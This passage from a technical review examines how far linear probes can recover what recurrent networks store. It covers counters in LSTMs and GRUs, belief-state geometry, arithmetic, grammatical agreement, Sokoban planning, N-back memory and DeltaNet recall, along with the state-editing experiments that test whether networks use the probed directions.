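Muškardin and colleagues gave their networks fifty times as many training strings. They sampled the strings at random, whereas the earlier network's rejected strings were rearrangements of accepted ones. In the language with one 3, random strings would include some with no 3 and some with several, so the network would have to distinguish the states that the earlier network merged. They also trained each network until it was nearly always right on validation data.

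Their measurements during training support this explanation. Ambiguity fell as accuracy rose (rank correlations of −0.87 for Elman networks, −0.96 for LSTMs and −0.90 for GRUs), so a probe can recover less from a network that has only partly learned a language.

Differences in architecture and scoring may also contribute. According to Muškardin and colleagues, Michalenko and colleagues used Elman networks. Michalenko and colleagues reported decoding accuracy on test data, whereas the later study scored its classifiers on the same hidden states used to fit them, which is more lenient. Researchers could separate these causes by training the same networks on both kinds of data and scoring the probes on new strings. Until then, the low accuracy Michalenko and colleagues reported is weak evidence against linear storage, particularly because their non-linear decoders did no better.

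### Counters in LSTMs and GRUs

No finite automaton can recognise the language $a^nb^n$, which consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A network must accept exactly as many b's as it has read a's, so it needs a different hidden state for each count. The natural variable to track is the number of a's minus the number of b's. The network must also reject strings in which an a follows a b.

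Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, argue that the LSTM's update rule suits this task and the GRU's does not. If an LSTM sets the forget and input gates of one entry to 1, and the new content to +1 for an a and −1 for a b, the entry becomes a counter:

$$c_t = c_{t-1} + 1 \;\text{ for a}, \qquad c_t = c_{t-1} - 1 \;\text{ for b}.$$

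After 100 a's and 100 b's, the counter returns to zero. It needs only the extreme values of the gates and of $\tanh$, which training can approach by making the weights large.

A GRU can only average the old value with a candidate. Suppose an entry keeps its update gate at 0.01 and uses a candidate of +1 for an a and −1 for a b:

$$h_t = 0.99\,h_{t-1} + 0.01 \;\text{ for a}, \qquad h_t = 0.99\,h_{t-1} - 0.01 \;\text{ for b}.$$

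The steps toward +1 get smaller as the entry rises. The first a adds 0.01, but the hundredth adds only 0.0037. After 100 a's the entry is 0.634. The first b then removes 0.016, so the entry is back at zero after about 49 b's. To count properly, the GRU would have to adjust its gates and candidates precisely to the entry's current value at every step. It also has to fit every count between −1 and 1, so with limited precision a single entry can't count indefinitely.

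Weiss and colleagues mention that a GRU could also count by dividing an entry by a constant for each symbol. With a gate of 0.5 and a candidate of 0, an entry that starts at 1 becomes $2^{-n}$ after $n$ symbols. The GRU can't reverse this by doubling, so it would need a second entry to count the b's. A linear regression on this entry would also recover the count poorly, explaining only 64% of the variance in $n$ when counts from 1 to 10 are equally common. A linear classifier with ten answers could in principle still pick the right count every time, as with the numbered symbols earlier, but the values for 9 and 10 are only 0.001 apart.

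To see what networks learn in practice, Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten-dimensional hidden states on $a^nb^n$, with $n$ up to 100, and on $a^nb^nc^n$, with $n$ up to 50. Most test strings had slightly unequal symbol counts.

| Language | LSTM accuracy | GRU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $a^nb^n$ | 100% | 87.0% |
| $a^nb^nc^n$ | 98.6% | 86.9% |

In each test string, the count of each symbol was shifted separately by between −2 and 2. If the shifts are whole numbers and equally likely, only one string in five belongs to $a^nb^n$ and one in 25 to $a^nb^nc^n$, so rejecting every string would score about 80% on $a^nb^n$ and 96% on $a^nb^nc^n$. The GRU barely beat the first of those baselines and fell below the second.

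The LSTM was reliable on $a^nb^n$ up to $n = 256$, well beyond its training range. It then began to reject $a^nb^n$ and accept strings with one extra $b$, as a counter would if its upward and downward steps differed slightly. A mismatch of 0.002 per $a$–$b$ pair would add up to half a count after 250 pairs. The GRU began accepting strings with one extra $b$ at $n = 39$ and two extra at $n = 98$, both within its training range.

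When Weiss and colleagues plotted the cell state of an LSTM trained on $a^nb^n$, individual entries rose steadily during the a's and fell during the b's. The plot for $a^nb^nc^n$ showed two such counters. They found no clear counters in the GRUs trained on either language, although some entries of the $a^nb^n$ GRU may have counted within a limited range.

A linear probe can easily read a count from an entry that follows it in equal steps, so the LSTM's count is almost certainly linearly decodable from the cell state, though less easily from the hidden state. The GRU plots are harder to interpret because the researchers judged only by eye whether the count was readable, and a weighted sum of the ten entries could contain a count that no single entry shows. In intervention experiments with counts up to 20, Grant and colleagues found that GRUs can learn usable counts over a limited range.

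### Reading a count and testing whether it is zero

A linear probe that can read a count perfectly may still be unable to classify a string correctly. To recognise $a^nb^n$, the network has to accept when the difference between the numbers of a's and b's is 0 and reject when it is −1 or 1, and a single cut-off can't do this. Merrill, Weiss and colleagues (2020) use this problem in *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures* to show how a decoder's strength changes what a recurrent network can recognise.

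They compare an LSTM with the quasi-recurrent network (QRNN), a simpler related network whose gates depend only on the last few inputs, not the hidden state. To make proofs possible, they study saturated versions, in which every gate and every $\tanh$ takes only its extreme values. A saturated QRNN can count a's minus b's, but they prove it can't recognise $a^nb^n$ with a linear output layer. It can with a two-layer output, because its first layer can check separately that the count is not above zero and that it is not below zero.

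The LSTM doesn't need the stronger output layer. Its gates can respond to the hidden state, so it can stop a counter from going below zero. If there have been $i$ a's and $j$ b's, it can store

$$c^{(1)} = \max(0,\, i - j), \qquad c^{(2)} = \max(0,\, j - i).$$

Both are zero only when the counts are equal, so the linear output layer can test whether the sum of the corresponding hidden entries is zero. The LSTM performs the non-linear step in its recurrence. Recovering the count and detecting whether the counts are equal are therefore different tasks for a probe. A linear probe on a QRNN's state could succeed at the first and fail at the second, even though the state contains the information needed for both.

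### Updating a belief about a random source

For random sequences, a perfect predictor has to track probabilities. The Mess3 process, for example, is a hidden Markov model with three states, 1, 2 and 3, and three tokens, a, b and c. An observer sees only the tokens. At each step the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two with probability 0.05 each. It then emits a token with probabilities that depend on the new state. State 1 emits a with probability 0.85 and b and c with probability 0.075 each. State 2 favours b and state 3 favours c in the same way.

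The belief state is the probability distribution over the hidden states given all the tokens so far. If the first token is a, the belief goes from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). Suppose the next token is b. The update first allows for the source having moved and then multiplies each probability by the chance that this state emits b:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after a | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
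| After a possible move | 0.773 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Chance of emitting b | 0.075 | 0.850 | 0.075 |
| Product | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.009 |
| New belief | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

The products add up to 0.163, which is the probability that the observer should have given to b before seeing it. Dividing by this total turns the products back into probabilities. In general, if the row vector $\eta$ is the old belief and the matrix $T^{(x)}$ contains the probabilities of moving between each pair of states while emitting $x$, then

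$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The division makes the update non-linear. All optimal predictions, however far ahead, depend on the past only through $\eta$. Since its three entries add up to 1, every belief is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that sequences can produce form a fractal pattern there.

### Belief geometry in recurrent networks

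In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) tested whether networks learn this geometry just from predicting the next token. They trained one vanilla recurrent network, one GRU, one LSTM and one transformer on each of four sources. The recurrent networks had four layers with 64 units each. The training sequences were eight tokens long, and the training data did not include the sources' hidden states or the beliefs.

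The researchers concatenated the activations of all four layers into a 256-entry vector and fitted a linear regression from it to the correct belief. The regression covered every sequence of up to eight tokens that the source could produce (9,840 for Mess3), each weighted by its probability. Nearly all of these sequences probably appeared in training, so the experiment doesn't test longer or unfamiliar ones. However, memorising sequences would not by itself arrange the networks' states in the right geometry.

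Mess3 is the only one of the four sources with a finite set of hidden states. The other three need infinitely many, but a short vector can still summarise the past, with the same update formula, if its entries don't have to be probabilities. Such vectors come from quantum theory and from hypothetical theories that go beyond it, which explains the paper's title, but the data are ordinary token sequences. The Bloch Walk source, for example, has four tokens, and the summary of its past is a point in a disc.

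In all four architectures, the linear map reproduced the predicted geometry much more accurately after training than it did with randomly initialised networks. The text gives the following figures for two of the architectures:

| Measurement | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error compared with the network before training | LSTM and transformer on Bloch Walk | More than 80% lower |
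| Agreement between the angles of mapped and correct beliefs ($R^2$) | LSTM and transformer on Mess3, Bloch Walk and one further source | 0.99 to 1.00 |

For the vanilla networks and GRUs, Riechers and colleagues show the errors only in a bar chart, where they are low for the correct beliefs and high for the random networks, as with the LSTM. The random-network baseline matters because even an untrained recurrent network retains traces of recent tokens, and a regression on 256 entries could partly reconstruct a belief from them. An error 80% below the baseline leaves at most 4% of the baseline's squared error. Since there is only one network for each architecture and source, the results don't show how much the fit varies between training runs.

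The output layer alone doesn't guarantee that a linear regression will fit the belief well. For Mess3, the belief is a linear function of the next-token probabilities, but weighted sums of the last layer's state give the logarithms of those probabilities, up to a constant that all tokens share. A network that predicts well must therefore contain the belief, but possibly in a nonlinear form that a linear regression would fit less well.

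One of the other sources, FRDN, has only two tokens, so the next-token prediction is a single number. That number can't determine the summary, which has three free coordinates. Riechers and colleagues report a good linear fit for this source too, which suggests that the networks retain information that matters only for later predictions. The fit is less secure than for Mess3, because there are at most 510 sequences of up to eight tokens, and the regression has 257 adjustable parameters for each coordinate.

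### Tracking a summary and storing a sequence

The repeat task also has a known correct state, which is the sequence itself. With 30 symbols and up to nine tokens, an automaton for this task would need a separate state for each of about 20 trillion sequences, because the network must eventually produce a different output for each one. In the other tasks, many histories lead to the same state. For example, the strings "bb" and "abab" both leave the even-odd automaton in its even state, so a network can forget which one it read.

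The gap widens with length:

| What the network must retain | Bits after 9 symbols | Bits after 100 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the number of b's is even | 1 | 1 |
| The number of a's so far | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| A sequence of 30 possible symbols | 44 | 491 |

Merrill and colleagues classify recurrent networks by how the number of states they can reach grows with input length. This number stays constant for a saturated GRU but can grow as a power of the length for a saturated LSTM, which is enough for counters. Neither network can store every sequence exactly, because that would require exponential growth. These limits apply as inputs grow longer, so they don't explain why linear probes fail on small GRUs that store at most nine tokens.

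A more relevant difference is when the network needs the information. An automaton's next state depends on its whole current state, so a network that tracks it needs that state at every symbol. A belief state likewise affects every prediction. The update rules above take weighted sums of the old state, so the network can immediately use a summary that is linearly readable. By contrast, a GRU that repeats a sequence needs linear access only to the token it is about to output.

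The tasks also differ in which errors they tolerate. In Mess3, the exact belief depends on every token so far, so storing it could in theory take as many bits as storing the sequence. But the influence of old tokens fades, so a network that stores them imprecisely predicts almost as well. An onion code also gives some tokens very small contributions, but the network must eventually recover those tokens exactly.

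Riechers and colleagues also tested whether a linear map from the same networks could recover the state of a model that predicts from only the last three tokens. For Bloch Walk, this model has 64 states, one for each three-token sequence, so recovering its state after three or more tokens means identifying exactly which three came last. The linear map did this poorly. The angles between the mapped vectors agreed with the correct ones only to an $R^2$ of 0.42 to 0.56, compared with at least 0.99 for the belief. The individual tokens might still be linearly readable, because reading each token linearly doesn't guarantee that a linear map can identify the whole sequence. But next-token training doesn't reward a network for separating two sequences that lead to the same predictions, whereas training on the repeat task does.

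## Recurrent networks trained on language, planning and working memory

Nobody can list everything a recurrent network must store to predict the next word of a sentence or solve a puzzle, so researchers probe for one feature at a time, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Linear probes have recovered many of these features well, but success with one feature is weak evidence about how much of the whole state a linear probe could recover.

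If we added an entry to the state of the small GRUs that repeat sequences, and it held the number of tokens read so far, a linear probe would recover the length of every sequence but still only about 1% of the sequences themselves. The length carries at most 3.2 bits of information, compared with 44 bits for nine random tokens. A researcher who probed only for length would get a perfect score, which would give no indication of the other information in the state.

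When a linear probe chooses among $K$ answers, its choice also depends on at most $K-1$ directions in the state space, since only the differences between scores matter. A probe for singular or plural therefore uses a single direction, however many entries the state has.

### Nested arithmetic in a GRU

*Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017; published in a journal in 2018) is an early test of linear probes on GRUs. It was quoted earlier for the view that low probe accuracy suggests missing information. The GRUs had only 15 entries in the hidden state. They read bracketed sums and differences of whole numbers from −10 to 10, one symbol at a time, and a linear output layer gave the result. Training expressions had up to seven numbers, and test expressions had up to nine.

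Hupkes and colleagues compared two ways to solve the task. A recursive strategy works out each bracket separately and keeps unfinished results on a stack. A cumulative strategy keeps one running total and adds or subtracts each number as it arrives. For the expression ( 5 − ( ( 2 − 3 ) + 7 ) ), they pass through different values:

| After reading | Recursive: result in the current bracket | Cumulative: running total |
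|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | −1 |
| the last bracket | −1 | −1 |

They then trained linear probes, called diagnostic classifiers, to predict each strategy's values from the hidden state of their best GRU after every symbol. Across 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the running total and 0.52 with the recursive results. The two sets of values sometimes coincide, so a GRU that tracked only the running total would also produce some correlation with the recursive results. Another probe predicted whether the GRU was currently adding or subtracting. It was right 98 to 100% of the time for expressions with up to five numbers, and 93% for those with nine.

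The match with the cumulative strategy was imperfect. The probes did very well on expressions that nest to the left, such as ( ( 1 + 2 ) + 3 ), and poorly on those that nest to the right, such as ( 1 + ( 2 + 3 ) ). The GRUs also made larger errors on expressions that nest to the right, so the probes may have failed partly because the network had already lost the information.

A network that solves the task by tracking the running total and the current sign must also remember the signs outside the open brackets, and there are more of these to remember as nesting gets deeper. For example, after both "( 8 − ( ( 5 − 7" and "( ( ( 3 + 7", the total is 10 and the current sign is plus. If both continue with ") − 2", the total rises to 12 in the first case and falls to 8 in the second, because the signs outside the brackets differ. Hupkes and colleagues' probes recovered the running total and the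 current sign, but they did not probe for the outer signs.

They chose linear probes because the hidden state feeds directly into the output layer. This is a good reason to expect the final result to be linearly decodable, but a weaker reason to expect the same of the outer signs, which the network never outputs and uses only through its gates and its $\tanh$. They were more cautious about gates, whose values affect the network through a multiplication and a non-linearity, and suggested that probing them might require a non-linear classifier.

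Linear probes can still recover some quantities from gates. Foo and Chang (2026), in *Estimating the Conditional Forecast-Revision Scale in Sequential Models*, studied how much a new observation typically changes a forecast, given everything observed before it. The forget gate of a trained recurrent network did not track this quantity when they read it directly, but a linear probe on the full vector of gate values did. The probe again recovered a single number at each step, from a vector that may encode much else.

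### Grammatical number in an LSTM language model

*Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) then applied diagnostic classifiers to a network trained on ordinary text, an LSTM with two layers of 650 units that Gulordava and colleagues had trained to predict the next word. In English, the model has to store whether the subject is singular or plural until it reaches the verb. This is harder when a noun of the opposite number, which linguists call an attractor, comes between them, as in "the label on the bottles is".

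Giulianelli and colleagues ran the model on 1,000 sentences with five words between subject and verb, and trained classifiers to predict from the model's vectors at each word whether the verb was singular or plural. They do not explicitly say that the classifiers are linear, but they follow the method of Hupkes and colleagues, who used linear ones. The table gives the classifiers' average accuracy over all the words of new sentences. Guessing would score 50%.

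| Vector | Sentences where the model preferred the right verb form | Sentences where it preferred the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, hidden state | 74% | 57% |
| First layer, cell state | 76% | 58% |
| Second layer, hidden state | 90% | 62% |
| Second layer, cell state | 91% | 65% |

The probe's accuracy is linked to the model's choice of verb, which suggests that both depend on the same information. But the feature carries little information. A probe that is right 90% of the time recovers about half a bit, assuming that singular and plural are equally common and the errors are symmetric. The same vectors must also hold whatever else the model uses to predict the next word, such as the topic, the tense and any open quotation marks.

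*Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) found case, number and part of speech in the states of an LSTM trained to restore missing word endings in Basque. The study's classifiers were MLPs with two hidden layers, so the result doesn't show whether a linear probe could recover these features.

Giulianelli and colleagues next trained a separate classifier for each step from the subject to the verb, and tested every classifier at every other step. In sentences the model handled correctly, classifiers trained at the steps between the subject and the verb worked almost equally well at one another's steps. Classifiers trained at the subject or at the verb transferred poorly. The model therefore seems to encode number one way at the subject and another way between the subject and the verb. A single probe trained on all steps has to fit both codes, so its accuracy can fall mid-sentence even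 though the information is still there.

In sentences that the model got wrong, probe accuracy fell below 50% after the attractor. Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that the states no longer contained the information. However, a two-way classifier that is reliably wrong would still be informative, because one could reverse its answers. Scores below chance may mean that the state now held the attractor's number, which is by definition the opposite of the subject's. The test sets had only about 50 to 100 sentences, so some of the shortfall could be noise.

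### Correcting the verb by editing the state

The classifiers were already less accurate at the subject in the sentences that the model later got wrong, before any attractor had appeared. Giulianelli and colleagues therefore stopped the model just after the subject and moved its hidden and cell states in both layers slightly toward the correct answer. If the classifier is a logistic regression with weights $w$, which gives the probability $p$ to "plural", and $y$ is 1 for plural and 0 for singular, the edit is

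$$h' = h + 0.5\,(y - p)\,w.$$

The state moves along the probe's direction, and it moves furthest when the probe assigns high probability to the wrong label. The model then processes the rest of the sentence as usual.

After the edit at the subject, the network preferred the right verb form in 85.4% of sentences, up from 78.1%. In nonsense versions of the same sentences, made by replacing words with random ones of the same grammatical type, the share rose from 70.7% to 75.6%. Classifiers at later steps also became more accurate, including those on the gates, which had not been edited, so the change at the subject spread through the rest of the computation.

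The test set has only 41 original sentences and nine nonsense versions of each. The percentages correspond to an increase from 32 to 35 correct original sentences and from 261 to 279 correct nonsense ones. Giulianelli and colleagues report no comparison with edits of the same size in random directions. The result is reasonable evidence that the model uses the direction the probe found, but most of the errors remained. Those errors may depend on parts of the state that the probe did not read, or the edits may have been too small to reverse them.

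### Future box moves in Sokoban

A plan is a larger thing to probe for than grammatical number, because it covers many future moves. Researchers have looked for plans in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets on a grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The training levels have four boxes and an 8 × 8 playing area.

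Guez and colleagues designed the network in 2019 as a stack of convolutional LSTMs. Each of its three layers keeps a 32-entry hidden state and a 32-entry cell state for every square of the grid. The same weights update every square, using the states of that square and its neighbours. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move. It learns from rewards, without a built-in model of the game or search procedure. It solves more levels when it receives the first image of a level several times before it has to move, which suggests that it uses the extra computation to plan.

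In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe to predict which way the agent would next push a box from each square, if at all. The labels came from the agent's later moves. The probe used the same weights for every square, and its input was the 192 numbers that the network's three layers stored at that square. On hard levels, it detected at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

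Most squares never see a push, so a probe could get high accuracy by always answering "never". Taufeeque and colleagues therefore report F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted pushes that occur with the share of actual pushes that the probe predicts. They also edited the state along the probes' directions and checked whether the agent changed its behaviour to match:

| Target of the probe | F1 score | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
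|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next box push from a square | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's next move through a square | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

If $p$ holds the probe's weights for the desired direction, the edit raises the score $p \cdot h$ to a chosen level $\alpha$ with the smallest possible change to the state:

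$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\max(0,\ \alpha - p \cdot h).$$

For example, if the score is 10, $\alpha$ is 30 and the squared length of $p$ is 4, the edit adds $5p$ and the score rises by 20. Taufeeque and colleagues also set the scores for the other directions to zero.

The best-case figure of 82.5% counts a success if at least one of three alternative directions worked, because the agent often did not make pushes that would have left a box stuck. Three independent attempts that each succeed 49.3% of the time would include at least one success in 87% of cases, so the best-case figure adds little to the 49.3% average. The average is still strong evidence that the network uses the box directions. The next-box probe predicts fairly well, but edits along its direction seldom change what the agent does.

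Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, had trained an agent of the same design and introduced the probes for box and agent directions. Their smallest probes used only the 32 cell-state entries of one layer at one square and had 160 weights. These did far better than control probes trained on the visible board, where the positions of walls, boxes and targets partly predict where a box will go. Adding the eight surrounding squares to the input helped the control probes considerably but barely helped the cell-state probes, so the network seems to store each planned move at the square where it will happen.

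Bush and colleagues also steered the agent by adding a probe's weight vector to its state. On 200 levels they had built by hand, the agent then formed and carried out the plan they had chosen. Taufeeque and colleagues report that the more precise edit described above was needed on hard standard levels.

A low probe score can also mean that the network has not yet computed the feature. The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. At the start of these circles, the F1 score for box directions was 51%, compared with 68% at similar times in other episodes. The score rose by 0.96 points per step during the circles, compared with 0.60 otherwise. In a repeat-task network, the whole sequence is already in the state when probing begins, so this can't explain the 1% score.

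Taufeeque and colleagues found no linear representation of a plan's value. They take this, with low confidence, as evidence that the agent does not compare several plans by their value. The failed probe is weak evidence, because the network might encode value non-linearly or compare plans by some other quantity.

In a separate experiment, they replaced the network's output layers with linear probes for the next action and a simple rule for combining their results over the grid. This version could play on larger boards and solved 64 of 484 levels that were more than ten squares long in both dimensions. It still ran the original recurrent layers with their complete state, so the probes could choose a move without having to recover the information the network needed to work out later moves.

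### Single channels in place of probes

Each layer of the network stores 32 entries, called channels, at every square. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of the hidden state by hand in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They found that many of the network's planned moves have their own channels, whereas a linear probe may combine all the channels at a square.

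| What the channel represents | Number of channels |
|---|---|
| Box moves in one direction | 20 |
| Agent moves in one direction | 10 |
| Moves in two or more directions | 29 |
| The agent's next action | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| Nothing the researchers could identify | 21 |

A single channel is the simplest linear readout, with only one nonzero weight. Editing box channels changed the agent's action in 86.3% of cases by the best-case measure, compared with 82.5% for the earlier box probe, and the uncertainties overlap. For agent moves the difference was much larger, 53.2% compared with 20.7%. The earlier agent probe therefore scored low partly because of the direction of the edit. Yao and colleagues stress that the weights that best read a feature need not be the best vector for changing it.

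The box probe's target was only the next push from each square, but the channels also held a second push. When two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, the network stores the second push in a long-term channel while a short-term channel holds the first. Once the first box has passed, the second push moves to its own short-term channel. Even a probe with a perfect score on its target would not have recovered the second push, which was linearly readable from the same state.

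To test how much the plan depends on these channels, the 2025 paper removed what selected channels carried over from earlier steps but let them respond to the current input. Doing this to the 59 channels for box and agent paths (the first three rows of the table) reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. The reduction was 10.5% for the other 37 channels and 41.3% for 37 path channels chosen at random.

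Of those in this section, this experiment comes closest to explaining a network's whole state. It suggests that most of what the agent must remember to solve a level is in channels with a known meaning. It does not measure what share of the information is linearly decodable, because channels can hold very different amounts of information. Some of the 21 unidentified channels may matter, and the list omits the cell state, which the LSTM also carries forward.

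### Remembered objects in N-back tasks

In an N-back task, a person or network sees a series of objects and reports whether each one matches the object shown $N$ steps earlier. *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models* used series of six pictures, with $N$ from 1 to 3. The match could be in location, category or identity. An image-recognition network processed each picture and passed its output to a GRU, an LSTM or a simple recurrent network. All the recurrent networks reached over 90% accuracy on objects seen from new angles.

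The researchers trained linear support vector classifiers to separate one value of a property from all the others, for example "bottom left" from the other three locations. All the classifiers reached at least 85% accuracy on held-out data, both for the current object and for earlier ones. That threshold is modest because, with four equally common locations, a classifier that always outputs "no" is right 75% of the time unless the two classes are balanced.

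Networks trained on several properties also retained those that the current task did not need. Networks trained on only one property preserved the others less well. A classifier trained on GRU or LSTM states from one task often failed on states from another, whereas simple recurrent networks encoded the properties in much the same way across tasks.

Classifiers also failed to transfer across time steps. One that could read an object from the state when the object appeared did much worse on later states, although new classifiers trained on those states could read the same object. This can happen if, for example, a state stores $x$ as $(x, 0)$ and the next update rotates it to $(0, x)$. A researcher who probed only the first entry would then recover nothing and wrongly conclude that the network had forgotten $x$, even though a probe on the second entry would recover it perfectly.

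A classifier trained on the first object at the moment it appeared worked equally well on the second object when that one appeared. Every new object therefore enters the state in the same code, which then changes regularly with the object's age. A rotation could convert the classifiers for one step into accurate classifiers for another. The same rotation worked for a different object of the same age, but not for the same object one step later. In a purely linear recurrence, by contrast, every step would apply the same transformation. When the network had to compare an old object with a new one, the old object's code moved partly back toward its original form.

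To test whether the network uses these directions, the researchers pushed its states across a classifier's boundary and let the network continue. The probability of answering "match" dropped, as it should if the remembered object had changed. But the probability of answering "no match", the correct response to a changed object, stayed about the same, and the network became more likely to give no answer. The edit interfered with the comparison but did not cleanly replace one remembered object with another.

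The N-back state is easier to list than a language model's, because the task needs only a few properties of at most three earlier objects. But separate scores for each property don't measure how often all the properties can be read together, just as accuracy on single tokens doesn't measure the share of whole sequences recovered.

### Recall from a fixed matrix state

Some newer recurrent designs carry a matrix from step to step instead of a vector. One of them, DeltaNet, stores pairs of vectors, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It writes a pair into the matrix $S$ and later reads it with a query $q$ as follows:

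$$S_t = S_{t-1}(I - \beta k k^\top) + \beta v k^\top, \qquad o = S_t q.$$

If the key has length 1 and $\beta$ is 1, the first term erases whatever the matrix would have returned for $k$ and the second writes $v$ in its place, so reading with $q = k$ gives $v$. Other pairs are unaffected if their keys are at right angles to $k$. For any fixed query, each entry of $Sq$ is a weighted sum of the entries of $S$, so one might expect linear probes to work well here.

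Larson (2026), in *Constant-Memory Recall*, trained a small variant of DeltaNet to remember 32 new pairs of words in each sequence. The model has two blocks, each with a 64 × 64 matrix. When given one word from a pair, it chose the correct partner from the 32 candidates 99.95% of the time. Setting the first matrix to zero before that word was given reduced accuracy to 3.4% or less in all three training runs, which is about the level of guessing. Zeroing the second matrix made almost no difference, so the answer had to come through the first.

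Larson then fitted linear regressions to predict the vector of the correct word, using 24,576 examples. Larson measured success by the cosine between the predicted and correct vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, and set the threshold at 0.9.

| Input to the probe | Average cosine | Average cosine with shuffled labels | Share above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First matrix, read with the first block's query | 0.118 | 0.112 | 0% |
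| Second matrix, read with its actual query | 0.167 | 0.104 | 0% |
| Vector just before the output layer | 0.894 | 0.094 | 67% |

The readout from the first matrix did hardly better than the shuffled control, even though the model can't answer without that matrix. Larson warns that this does not show that every linear readout would fail, or that the model stores the pairs non-linearly. The strength of the penalty on large weights was chosen using the same examples used to score the probes, but that would tend to raise the scores, so it can't explain why they were so low.

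The warning is worth taking seriously because each probe received only the 64 numbers that one query produced, not all 4,096 entries of the matrix. The model also processes six question tokens before it answers, and the useful readout may occur at a different token or with a different query.

The threshold is also much stricter than the task requires. In the three main training runs, the model answered at least 99.9% of questions correctly, and its output layer chose the answer from the vector in the last row of the table, but only 69% to 95% of the probe's predictions from that vector passed the threshold. To choose the right word, the output layer only has to give it a higher score than the other 31, as with the tokens of the repeat task.

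The number of dimensions may have made the threshold unreachable. The model's word vectors have 256 entries. If the target vectors also have 256 entries and point in unrelated directions, a linear map from 64 numbers can capture only about a quarter of their variance, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.5. The matrix readouts scored well below that, so this limit cannot fully explain their low scores. A fairer test of whether the stored pairs are linearly decodable would use a linear probe that chooses among the 32 candidate words, applied to the first matrix at each token of the question.
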